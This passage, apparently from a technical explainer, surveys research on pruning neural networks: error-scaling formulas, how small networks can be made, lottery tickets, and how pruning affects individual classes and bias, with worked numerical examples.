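
ε(d) = ε₀ × [(d² + b²) / (d² + p²)]^(γ/2), where b = p × (ε₁/ε₀)^(1/γ).

Here ε₀ is the error of the unpruned network, ε₁ is the error on the high plateau, and γ sets how steeply the error rises. The low plateau ends near d = b, and the high plateau begins near d = p. When d is far above b, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays at ε₀. Between b and p, the error is roughly ε₀ × (b/d)^γ. When d is far below p, the error approaches ε₁.

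As an illustration with invented values, take ε₀ = 8%, ε₁ = 72%, γ = 0.5 and p = 0.001. The ratio of the two errors is 9, so b = 0.001 × 9² = 0.081, and the low plateau should end when about 8% of the weights remain. With 5% of the weights kept, the error is

8% × [(0.05² + 0.081²) / (0.05² + 0.001²)]^0.25 = 8% × 3.62^0.25 ≈ 11.0%.

| Weights kept | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
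| 20% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 11.0% |
| 2% | 16.3% |
| 1% | 22.8% |
| 0.1% | 60.5% |

Removing half of the weights raises the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. Going from 10% to 5% of the weights adds about two points, and going from 2% to 1% adds 6.5. Where the error rises steeply, each halving of the remaining weights multiplies it by about √2, or 1.4.

Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each network configuration, using more than 4,000 pruned ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The predictions differed from the measured errors by less than 2% on average, with a standard deviation below 4%. These are relative differences, so for a true error of 10%, a typical prediction would be within about half a percentage point of it.

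They then extended the formula to networks of different depth l and width w. Away from the low plateau, networks have about the same error if they agree in the product

l^φ × w^ψ × d,

where φ and ψ are two further fitted constants. This version has five constants for all 4,301 CIFAR-10 networks, and its deviations had a standard deviation of 5.8%. Retraining the same network from a different random start already produced a variation of 3.4%, so much of the remaining deviation may be noise. The formula also fitted 274 pruned networks trained on ImageNet.

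The product rule explains why it can be wasteful to start from a very large network. Suppose ψ is 1.2, again an invented value. Doubling the width lets the share of weights kept fall by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, at the same error. But the wider network starts with four times as many weights, so it still keeps about 1.7 times as many as the narrower one. Starting too small is also wasteful, because a network on its low plateau has weights it could lose with almost no increase in error. The smallest network for a given error comes from pruning a moderately larger one past its bend. On CIFAR-10, the predicted minimum number of weights was within 25% of the measured one.

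For MobileNetV2, by contrast, the largest starting network gave the best result. But Ye and colleagues tried nothing larger than the standard size, so they may not have reached the point where extra width becomes a disadvantage.

The formula ignores the slight improvement that light pruning often brings, and Rosenfeld and colleagues established it only for removing single weights by magnitude with repeated retraining. They report similarly good fits for some other architectures and datasets, but leave other pruning methods to future work. The newer curves for whole units by Kuniya and Ohkubo and by Maroudis and Xydis also begin with a plateau and then fall. However, neither pair fitted the formula to their data, so their results do not confirm that a power law holds for units.

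### How fast greedy selection closes the gap

Ye and colleagues proved how quickly the loss can fall as units are added. They consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its N units' contributions. Their procedure starts with no units and at each step adds the one that lowers the training loss most. It may pick the same unit more than once. After n steps, the loss is at most

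best loss + C/n,

where C is a constant and the best loss is the lowest that any weighted average of all N units can achieve. If the large network is flexible enough, the best loss is zero and the bound improves to C/n², with a different constant.

Both rates follow from the way errors add up. The vector vᵢ lists unit i's error on each training example, which is its contribution minus the correct output. The error of the selected network is the sum of the n chosen vᵢ, divided by n. If some weighted average of the units fits the data perfectly, the vᵢ average to zero with those weights, so at each step some unit increases the squared length of the sum by at most a fixed amount V. After n steps the squared length is at most nV. Dividing the sum by n divides its squared length by n², so the squared error is at most V/n.

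The faster rate requires that, whatever the direction of the accumulated error, some unit has a large enough component in the opposite direction. The accumulated error then stays within a fixed length, and dividing it by n makes the squared error proportional to 1/n². The table compares the two rates for an invented case in which the loss after ten selections is 0.08 above the best possible.

| Selections | Gap at rate 1/n | Gap at rate 1/n² |
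|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 80 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

At the slower rate, the first ten additional selections lower the loss by 0.004 each, and the last 40 by 0.00025 each. The rates are upper limits on the loss, so a real network may improve faster. In a simulation with a network of 1,000 units, the loss fell roughly as 1/n² for the selected networks, compared with roughly 1/n for small networks trained directly.

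The proofs apply to training loss in a regression task, with bounded inputs and a bounded, smooth activation function. For the faster rate, the network must also be able to fit its training labels exactly, even after small arbitrary changes to them, which roughly means having more independent units than training examples. ResNet50's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, far fewer than ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a similar rate holds for deep networks but have not proved it. The MobileNetV2 curve can't confirm the conjecture because it shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

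They also show that the opposite procedure, which starts from the full network and at each step drops the unit whose removal does the least harm, has no such guarantee. In tests on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, it gave lower accuracy than adding units.

*How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) later used the same procedure and pointed out that choosing a unit several times changes its output weight, which could count as a form of training. The selected units are therefore not strictly a sufficient set, because they no longer have their original output weights. The procedure also minimises the average loss over all examples, so in a task with 1,000 classes it may leave out a unit that matters to only one class.

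## What limits how small a network can be made?

A pruned network may stop working because it has too few units for any network to do the task. It may also stop working at a size where some network could do the task, either because the trained network contains no working part that small or because the pruning method failed to find one that exists. A retention curve alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

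### What the number of classes requires

The number of classes by itself hardly limits how small a layer can be. Suppose the last hidden layer has only two units, so that each picture becomes a point in a plane. Place K classes at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and use the coordinates of each class's point as its weights in the output layer. A picture exactly at its class's point then gets a score of 1 for that class and cos(2π/K) for the two neighbouring classes, which are its closest rivals. The lead is

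1 − cos(2π/K),

which is above zero for any K, so two units can separate any number of classes. Units that never output negative numbers can do the same, because the biases can compensate for shifting the whole circle.

Noise limits how small a network can be, because a picture's point can move only sin(π/K) before it is closer to a neighbouring class. The last column of the table gives the share of pictures labelled wrongly when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 shifts each coordinate.

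| Classes on the circle | Lead over the neighbours | Distance to a wrong label | Wrong labels with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.31 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 95% |

Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 would increase the lead and the noise by the same factor, but adding units does help. If each class has its own unit, which outputs 1 for that class and 0 for the others, the lead is 1 and the distance to a wrong label is 0.71, regardless of the number of classes.

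In a real classifier, most of the noise is variation among the images. The earlier layers have to map beds of every shape, seen from every angle, to nearby points. No formula gives the number of units this takes, so researchers can only train small networks and see which ones work. A network that works proves that the task needs no more units than it has, but a failure may only mean that training missed a solution.

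### Wider networks keep more weights

Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, trained networks with hidden layers of just 30 and 10 units to classify handwritten digits, and these networks classified over 90% of the digits correctly. A network 50 times as wide could contain a network this small, so one might expect pruning to reduce it to the same size.

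To test this, they trained fully connected networks of five widths to the same loss on MNIST. They then removed the smallest 2% of each layer's weights at a time, without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They call what remains the core. The last column of the table shows their average shares multiplied by the size of each network.

| Units in the two hidden layers | Weights before pruning | Share in the core | Weights in the core |
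|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 23,920 | 70.6% | about 17,000 |
| 150 and 50 | 125,600 | 50.7% | about 64,000 |
| 300 and 100 | 266,200 | 43.3% | about 115,000 |
| 600 and 200 | 592,400 | 39.0% | about 231,000 |
| 1,500 and 500 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | about 622,000 |

The widest network needed 32% of its weights. It would have needed only 6% if the core had stayed at 115,000 weights as the networks got wider. Its core was larger than the entire next widest network before pruning. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, and in a small ResNet the core was between 53% and 55% of the weights at every width.

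The task can therefore require far fewer weights than pruning leaves in the trained network. About 17,000 weights are enough for the digits, but this kind of pruning cannot get the widest network below 622,000. Schoots and colleagues note that removing the smallest weights is unlikely to find the smallest working subnetwork, so 622,000 is an upper bound on that subnetwork's size. They counted weights rather than units, but Casper and colleagues, using random removals, also found more indispensable units in wider networks.

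It is unclear why training uses so much of the available space. Weights that start small may stay small and unimportant, so that the same share is always dispensable. Schoots and colleagues compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training, which would overlap by 16% by chance. The overlap was about 59% in the convolutional layers of networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, so this may be part of the explanation there. It was only 3% in the first hidden layer of the widest digit network, which rules out the explanation for that network. Wider networks may also learn different functions or use the extra room for more specialised units, but the evidence for both is preliminary.

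### A guarantee for wide layers

A mathematical result from December 2025 gives conditions under which a smaller working network must exist. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, consider fully connected networks and make four main assumptions:

- The activation functions output zero for a zero input and never magnify the difference between two inputs. ReLU meets this condition.
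- No layer stretches its input by more than a factor c₁.
- No weight is larger than c₂/√n, where n is the number of the layer's inputs or outputs, whichever is greater.
- The list of numbers that describes a picture has a length of at most 1.

They assume nothing else about the data. Choose a share p of the weights to keep and an error level ξ between 0 and 1. If the layers to prune are wide enough and have far more inputs than outputs, there is a network that keeps roughly the share p of their weights and whose output differs from the original's by a mean squared distance of at most

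c₁²ᵐ (1 + ξ)ᵐ ξ,

where m is the number of layers. The result also covers a layer that expands its input, provided that the next layer narrows it again. Further versions cover the removal of whole units and whole convolutional filters.

The proof sets each weight w to w/p with probability p and to zero otherwise. For p = 0.25, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.4 a quarter of the time and zero the rest of the time, so its average is still 0.1. Because the average doesn't change, the slope of the loss has no effect on average and only the curvature matters. Optimal Brain Damage also uses only the curvature, but it assumes that training has converged, and this proof doesn't need that assumption.

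The procedure tosses the coins one at a time, always choosing the weight whose toss changes the loss least on average. Each toss has little effect in a wide layer because the weights there are small. Together, these bound the average error over all coin tosses, and some outcome must be at least as good as the average.

A simplified case shows why the layer needs many inputs. If all the coins are tossed at once in a layer with more inputs than outputs, the expected squared error is at most

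c₂² × (1 − p)/p × (number of outputs / number of inputs).

Adding inputs averages out the errors, while every added output contributes an error of its own.

Real layers fall far short of the theorem's requirements. El Cheairi and colleagues measured c₁ ≈ 3.2 and c₂ ≈ 20.5 in ResMLP, an image classifier built from fully connected layers. With these values, keeping half of the weights requires more than 4,000 inputs per output, even if an unspecified constant in the condition is as large as 1. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has about six inputs per output. The error bound also grows quickly with depth because it includes the factor c₁²ᵐ, which is about 11,000 for four layers with c₁ = 3.2.

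Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a smaller network exists, and it does not rule out much smaller ones. Because it bounds the average error, the pruned network could stop recognizing a rare class and still meet the bound. The proof also enlarges the surviving weights and caps the length of each pruned layer's output, so the remaining units are not strictly a sufficient set.

El Cheairi and colleagues also ran small simulations, including one on 64-pixel images of digits. They kept about 37% of the weights in the pruned layer, and the error fell as they widened that layer. This need not conflict with the growing cores that Schoots and colleagues found, because El Cheairi and colleagues widened only one layer, which changes its ratio of inputs to outputs. Schoots and colleagues widened both hidden layers together, which kept the ratio between them the same, so the theorem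 gives no reason to expect a smaller share there.

### When pruning empties a layer

A pruning method can destroy a network by removing every weight in one layer, even when plenty of weights remain in the others, and further training can't repair the damage. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020), Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues studied this failure, known as layer collapse, in networks pruned before training.

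The compression ratio is the original number of weights divided by the number left. A network with N weights in L layers can reach a ratio of at most N/L, which leaves one weight per layer. Most methods remove all the weights in some layer at a much lower ratio, and which layer empties first depends on the method. Random pruning first empties the layer with the fewest weights. Pruning by magnitude first empties the widest layer, because the usual random starting weights are smaller in wide layers. Methods that use gradients first empty the layer with the most weights.

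The gradient methods fail because of a conservation law. Their scores resemble weight times gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a weight grows by a small percentage. Increasing all the weights into a ReLU unit by 1% has the same effect as increasing all the weights out of it by 1%, so both groups have the same total score. In a simple network without biases, every layer therefore has the same total score, so a layer with more weights has a lower average score per weight.

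Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights, another has 100,000, and the scores in each layer add up to 100. The average score is then 0.1 in the small layer and 0.001 in the large one. If scores vary little within each layer, keeping the 1,000 highest-scoring weights overall keeps the whole small layer and removes every weight from the large one, although keeping 500 from each would have left the network connected. Recomputing the scores after each small cut prevents this. As the large layer shrinks, its average score rises, and once it is down to 1,000 weights, both layers lose weights at the same rate.

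Tanaka and colleagues built this into a method called SynFlow. To score a weight, it multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path through that weight, then adds up the products. It recomputes the scores 100 times during pruning. They proved that repeated scoring of this kind avoids collapse whenever possible if each cut is small enough. Across 12 combinations of networks and datasets, SynFlow was consistently the most accurate of five methods at compression ratios above about 32. At lower ratios, two gradient methods were sometimes more accurate.

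Because collapse can be avoided, a sudden drop on a retention curve may come from the pruning method, even when the network and the task would allow more pruning. Avoiding collapse does not guarantee a useful network, however, since one weight per layer can't distinguish 100 classes.

### Sharp drops near 1% of the connections

Accuracy can also drop suddenly when the network is retrained throughout pruning. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, reported such drops in a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional network. They used MNIST and KMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten Japanese characters. They removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps and retrained after each.

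One study reports that up to 98% of the connections could be removed with minimal loss of accuracy. The fully connected network's accuracy collapsed on MNIST when less than 1% of its connections remained, and on KMNIST at about 1.2%, after already declining. Schoots and colleagues, who did not retrain, had to keep at least 32% of the weights in their digit networks. The networks differ, but retraining probably explains most of this gap.

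Pesce and colleagues also mention working subnetworks with as little as 0.1% of the original parameters. Their main text gives no accuracy at that size, which is well below the point where the fully connected network collapsed on KMNIST. The figure is best read as an extreme case for small networks on easy ten-class tasks.

They interpret the drop as a phase transition, like the sudden loss of magnetism in heated iron, and suggest that it follows the same law in other networks. The evidence for this is thin. They tested two networks, and in one of the four combinations the fluctuations were too large to estimate the law's exponents. A true phase transition should also become sharper in larger systems, and checking this requires testing several sizes of the same network.

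Pruning in equal steps may also exaggerate how sudden the drop is. Each step removes 0.02% of the original connections, which is 2% of those left when 1% remain but 20% when 0.1% remain. The drop would look less steep on a logarithmic scale, where Rosenfeld and colleagues' power law describes a more gradual rise in error.

### Pruned networks and small networks trained from scratch

If a small network can learn the task directly, the large network's weights do not limit how small it can be. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested this by pruning networks and then either fine-tuning the remaining weights or replacing them with new random ones and training from scratch. The table shows some of their results for networks trained from scratch, using up to about as much computation as it took to train the large network.

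| Network and pictures | Removed | Accuracy before pruning | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 50% of channels | 72.63% | 72.32% | 73.08% |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 60% of channels | 76.80% | 74.17% | 75.73% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% of channels | 70.84% | 68.62% | 71.18% |
| DenseNet-BC-100, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights | 95.24% | 94.19% | 93.44% |
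| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of weights | 76.15% | 76.09% | 74.91% |

In experiments that removed whole channels, training the pruned network from scratch usually did at least as well as fine-tuning it. In experiments that removed single weights, training from scratch did worse than fine-tuning on ImageNet and, for some heavily pruned networks, on CIFAR.

Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding good layer widths. When one method removed 60% of the channels in VGG-16, it left the second to sixth layers almost intact but cut the tenth, eleventh and twelfth from 512 channels to between 48 and 63. VGG networks with widths chosen this way needed only a fifth as many parameters to match the accuracy of evenly narrowed ones. In ResNets and DenseNets, pruning removed similar shares of the channels from all stages and often had no advantage over even narrowing.

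Their comparison may have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned for only 20 epochs, at the lowest learning rate used for the large network. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) fine-tuned a filter-pruned ResNet-34 for 90 epochs with better learning rates, and the result beat the same pruned network trained from scratch. In the tests of *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), fine-tuning also generally beat training from scratch, by a clear margin on ImageNet. Shi (2026) describes fine-tuning as often necessary.

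The inherited weights therefore seem to help on harder tasks, but they don't make a network much smaller. Interpolation on Ye and colleagues' curve for MobileNetV2 suggests that fine-tuning reaches 69.0% accuracy with about 17% fewer operations than retraining from random weights.

### Lottery tickets

Some small networks may fail to learn only because they start from the wrong weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposes that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller one, called a winning ticket, that can match the large network's accuracy when trained alone for no more steps. To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin train the large network, remove the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeat. The tickets in their experiments had less than 10–20% of the original parameters, and they learned less well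 when given new random starting weights.

Liu and colleagues found that the advantage of the original starting weights over new random ones depends on the learning rate. They removed 80% of the weights from a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 in one step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the pruned network reached 90.92% accuracy from the original starting weights and 89.71% from new random ones. At the more usual rate of 0.1, the accuracies were 91.83% and 91.69%, a difference within the variation between runs. When they removed whole filters, the original starting weights did not help at either rate.

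In his doctoral thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle later made the more limited claim that typical vision networks contain such subnetworks from an early point in training. The weights are therefore reset to their values at that point rather than to their initial values. These subnetworks are about as small as those the best methods find by pruning after training, and they depend on both the pattern of connections and the starting weights. Finding them still requires training the large network first.

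Recent assessments differ in how firmly they accept the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) considers the phenomenon broadly established but says that finding tickets before training is impractical. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis, with substantial but not universal support, and says it is sensitive to the architecture. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) argues that pretrained language models contain many usable subnetworks, because further training by reinforcement learning works with a random subset of their parameters if the subset is large enough. But it cites a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues in which random subnetworks did worse than winning tickets on vision tasks.

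One reason random subnetworks do badly may be that they leave too few connections in a critical layer. Pesce and colleagues took the connections that survived pruning in their small networks and shuffled them so that every unit kept its number of connections. The shuffled networks could still learn, though less well than the original network, while equally small random subsets could not learn at all. Shuffling this way also preserves the number of connections in each layer, which choosing a random subset may not do.

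## What happens to individual classes when a network is pruned?

Retention curves usually show overall accuracy, so an engineer who stops pruning before the curve bends can still make the network much worse at a few classes. Experiments since 2019 have measured this damage class by class, and some of it seems to come from the pruning method. Engineers also use the effect deliberately, by pruning a network down to the classes they need or deleting the units that an unwanted class depends on.

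### Counting the affected classes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of sparsity (the share of weights removed). They removed the smallest weights gradually during training so the remaining weights could adjust. For each class, they tested whether class accuracy minus overall accuracy differed between the unpruned and pruned networks. They also counted the test images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones.

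| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

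The threshold for significance was 5%, so about 50 of 1,000 unaffected classes would pass it by chance. The 68 classes at 30% sparsity are weak evidence of harm, while 372 and 637 are far more than chance would produce. But these counts don't measure how much accuracy each class lost. If a class's accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a shift of about 1.5 points is significant when 30 pruned networks are compared with 30 unpruned ones. The counts also include classes that did better than average. Hooker and colleagues report that the average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the losses were concentrated in fewer classes.

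On CIFAR-10, one of the ten classes changed significantly at 30% and 50% sparsity, and two did at 90%. Chance alone would produce an average of half a class, so this is little evidence of harm. Hooker and colleagues suspect that even the pruned network had enough weights for ten classes.

They conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning. This holds for networks of similar size. Storing weights in 8 bits makes a network four times smaller and affected 119 classes, while removing 70% of the weights affected 372. But pruning affected fewer classes when the networks were equally accurate. Removing 30% of the weights gave the same overall accuracy as 8-bit storage and affected 68 classes.

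### The images that change

At 90% sparsity, the most common answer among 30 networks changed for 10.3% of the ImageNet test images. It also changed for 2,019 images (about 4%) when weights were stored in 16 bits, which hardly alters a network, so around 2,000 of the changes at 90% sparsity probably reflect ordinary differences between two sets of 30 networks. Heavy pruning would then account for the other roughly 3,100 images, or 6% of the test set.

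The affected images are hard to classify even for unpruned networks, which labelled only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. Among the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. About 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Some of the accuracy lost through pruning is therefore on images whose correct label is debatable.

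### Blond men and blond women

A year later, in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 to decide whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are blond. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false-positive rate, the share of non-blond people labelled blond, rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. The researchers link this to the training data, in which 14% of images show blond women and 0.85% show blond men.

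The table converts their relative changes into rates.

| Error | Women, unpruned | Women, 95% sparsity | Men, unpruned | Men, 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Blond but missed | 19.1% | 26.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| All errors | 7.2% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Pruning raised the false positive rate by 0.5 percentage points for men and 0.3 for women. The share of blonds missed rose by 5.3 points among men and 7.7 among women, and total errors grew by about a quarter in both groups, so which group pruning hurt more depends on the measure. The shortage of blond men in the training data does not explain the false positives well, because those are errors about men who are not blond, and CelebA has many of them. The shortage better explains why the unpruned network already missed 63% of blond men.

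### A range with no added bias

In her doctoral thesis, *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*, Iofinova (2026) found that networks can be pruned heavily on the same photographs without adding bias. The thesis includes work she published with Alexandra Peste and Dan Alistarh in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023). Her main measure is bias amplification. Suppose women are 70% of the people with wavy hair but 75% of those the network labels as wavy-haired. The network has exaggerated the connection by 5 percentage points, so bias amplification is 0.05.

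One study trained ResNet18 networks to predict 40 attributes at once and pruned them to between 80% and 99.5% sparsity. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.5% at 99% sparsity. Bias did not increase significantly up to 90–95% sparsity, but bias amplification clearly increased above that range. In networks trained on a single attribute, bias amplification hardly changed with sparsity but was high even without pruning. For "oval face", amplification with respect to gender was 0.15 in the unpruned single-attribute network and 0.04 in the unpruned 40-attribute network.

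Iofinova attributes the better accuracy of her pruned networks to a longer training schedule and to ranking weights across the whole network rather than within each layer. Her range of 90–95% sparsity may not hold for harder tasks. CelebA attributes are yes-or-no questions, while on ImageNet, 90% sparsity lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by four points.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) also traces most of the uneven damage to the pruning recipe, in this case pruning layer by layer, and attributes the rest to pruning itself. It studied small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from tables of numbers. The avoidable part of the damage may be smaller in image classifiers, whose first layer has thousands of weights and usually stays unpruned.

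### Rare classes and uncertain images

Why would the same pruning hurt one class more than another? Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper bound on the loss that pruning adds for a class or other group a:

added loss ≤ ‖gₐ‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ λₐ × ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms.

Here Δ is the change that pruning makes to the weights, gₐ is the gradient of the loss on the group's images, and λₐ is the greatest curvature of that loss in any direction.

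The first term can be large for rare classes. At the end of training, the gradient over all images is about zero, which is why Optimal Brain Damage drops this term. But the gradients of individual classes can be far from zero as long as they cancel out. With one class of 900 images and one of 100, 900g₁ + 100g₂ = 0, so the rarer class has an average gradient nine times as large. With more than two classes, the gradients can cancel in other ways, so rarer classes only tend to have larger gradients.

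The curvature term depends on how close images are to a decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. For two classes, the term contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it is about 25 times as large for an image the network is unsure about.

Tran and colleagues tested these ideas with a ResNet-18 that classified faces from UTKFace, a set of face photographs, into five ethnic groups. Under pruning, accuracy on the largest group (42% of the images) held steady or rose. Accuracy on the group "others" (7% of the images) started lower and dropped drastically. The smaller group also had larger gradients and curvature, as the theory predicts. But the experiment can't separate the effects of rarity, low accuracy and closeness to the decision boundary, because they occurred together. The theory also gives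 only an upper bound, so the group with the higher bound doesn't necessarily lose more.

Rarity doesn't fully explain which classes pruning harms. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, found uneven damage even when the classes seemed balanced. Heavy pruning made classes with below-average accuracy fall further behind, while moderate pruning narrowed the gaps. Pruning also doesn't always harm rare classes. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) applied pruning in contrastive learning, where a network learns features by comparing examples, and then trained a new classifier on those features. On unbalanced versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, pruning generally reduced the gap between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth.

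In Iofinova's experiments, pruning was much more likely to change the answer for an image if the unpruned network had been unsure about it. She then replaced the pruned network's answers with the unpruned network's for the 10% of images with the most uncertain predictions. This lowered average bias amplification with respect to gender by 0.019 at 99.5% sparsity but by only 0.004 at 80%. Much of the bias that heavy pruning adds therefore seems to come from these images.

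### Units that serve one class

Pruning may also remove units because few images depend on them. Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class out of 365 and doesn't affect the others. Overall accuracy then falls by 20/365, or 0.055 points. Removing a second unit lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on every class, so overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points. Pruning by effect on overall accuracy would therefore remove the first unit before the second, although one class loses 20 points. Removing ten units like the first, each affecting a different class, would lower overall accuracy by 0.55 points and accuracy on each of those ten classes by 20 points.

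Some units are class-specific, such as the bed unit found by Zhou and colleagues, but none of the pruning experiments above tested whether removing such units explains the uneven damage across classes. Hooker, Tran and Iofinova removed the smallest individual weights and did not measure any unit's effect on accuracy. This method would target class-specific units only if their weights were small, but Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit with larger weights tends to lower accuracy more on the class it affects most. The explanation is more plausible when pruning scores are based on the average loss or on how many images activate a unit.

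With such scores, the later layers would be most at risk. *Class-based Quantization for Neural Networks* (2022) estimated, for each filter in a small VGG network, how many of the ten CIFAR-10 classes it matters to. Most filters in the fifth layer mattered to only a few classes, while more of those in the second layer mattered to many.

### Reducing the damage

Tran and colleagues' remedy requires each group's loss to equal the overall loss during training. They tested it on a small network that predicted ethnicity from UTKFace photographs, measuring the gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. With 90% of the weights removed and the remedy applied after pruning, the gap fell from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. With 70% removed, the remedy made the gap slightly larger. In larger networks, they report smaller gaps than with ordinary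 pruning and comparable overall accuracy. Without the remedy, the small network's gap was 17.9 points with 30% of the weights removed and 13.4 with 90% removed, another case in which heavier pruning did not widen the differences.

The pruned networks predicted uncommon attributes too rarely, so Iofinova adjusted the probability required for a "yes" until they predicted each attribute at its true frequency. This lowered bias amplification by 0.01 to 0.02. Correcting the answers by hand for the most uncertain 5% of images lowered average bias amplification by 23% at 99.5% sparsity. Training five times as long reduced the highest bias amplification values in all pruned networks but had a mixed effect on the average.

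### Pruning for ten chosen classes

Losing classes doesn't matter if nobody needs them. A security camera may have to recognise people but not animals, so its network could do without the units that serve only animals. Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, propose concept-based pruning for such cases, where a concept is a class or a visible feature. It works as follows:

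1. Run labelled images through the network and record the activation of every neuron in the chosen layers. By default, leave out images that the network misclassifies.
2. For each concept, build a decision tree that predicts from these activations whether the concept is present.
3. Turn every branch that sorts its training images without error into a rule. An example is "if neuron 12 is at most 1.65 and neuron 543 is at most 3.21, the picture shows a horse".
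4. Keep all neurons that appear in at least one rule and delete the others.
5. Repeat with the smaller network until no more neurons drop out or accuracy becomes too low.

The method does not retrain the weights at any step. Formica and colleagues applied it to VGG-19 using RIVAL10, a set of 26,384 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each class combines two ImageNet classes. They pruned the two fully connected hidden layers for all ten classes together.

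| Rounds | Neurons in the first layer | Neurons in the second layer | Weights in the whole network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 143.7 million | 84.8% |
| 1 | 2,622 | 2,357 | 94.4 million | 81.7% |
| 10 | 1,241 | 1,088 | 53.6 million | 78.3% |
| 30 | 903 | 823 | 44.3 million | 76.8% |
| 70 | 744 | 676 | 39.9 million | 75.2% |

The network shrank by 72% and lost 9.6 points of accuracy. It became only 19% faster, because the convolutional layers, which the method left unchanged, account for over 99% of the arithmetic.

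Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, barely changed, falling from 90.7% to 90.1%. Formica and colleagues take this as a sign that the pruned network's answers remain reliable. Precision probably held up because the output layer still has all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In nearly every row of their results, recall is ten elevenths of accuracy, which would happen if they averaged over the ten classes plus an empty eleventh for all other answers. If so, precision over the ten real classes is about 99%, and almost all errors are pictures that received one of the 980 unwanted labels. Ignoring the scores for those labels might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy.

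This procedure stopped at 744 and 676 neurons, but fewer can do as well. A variant that uses only enough rules to cover 95% of a concept's training images reached 74.9% accuracy with 510 and 422 neurons. When the trees also learned from misclassified images, accuracy fell to 40.5% with 664 neurons in the first layer and about 270 in the second, so the choice of neurons matters.

A decision tree finds neurons that predict a class, but these may not be the neurons the network uses. Formica and colleagues compare versions of their method with each other, but not with methods that remove random neurons or those with small weights. It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from keeping only ten classes, since pruning for all 1,000 might shrink these layers considerably too.

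### Class-based scores and random choice

Earlier methods of pruning for chosen classes used simpler scores. *CRISP* (2023) estimates how much removing a weight would change the loss on the classes a user wants, using gradients averaged over a small sample of images from those classes. It removes weights that are small, have small gradients, or both. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) describes a score for whole filters, averaged over the images of the chosen classes.

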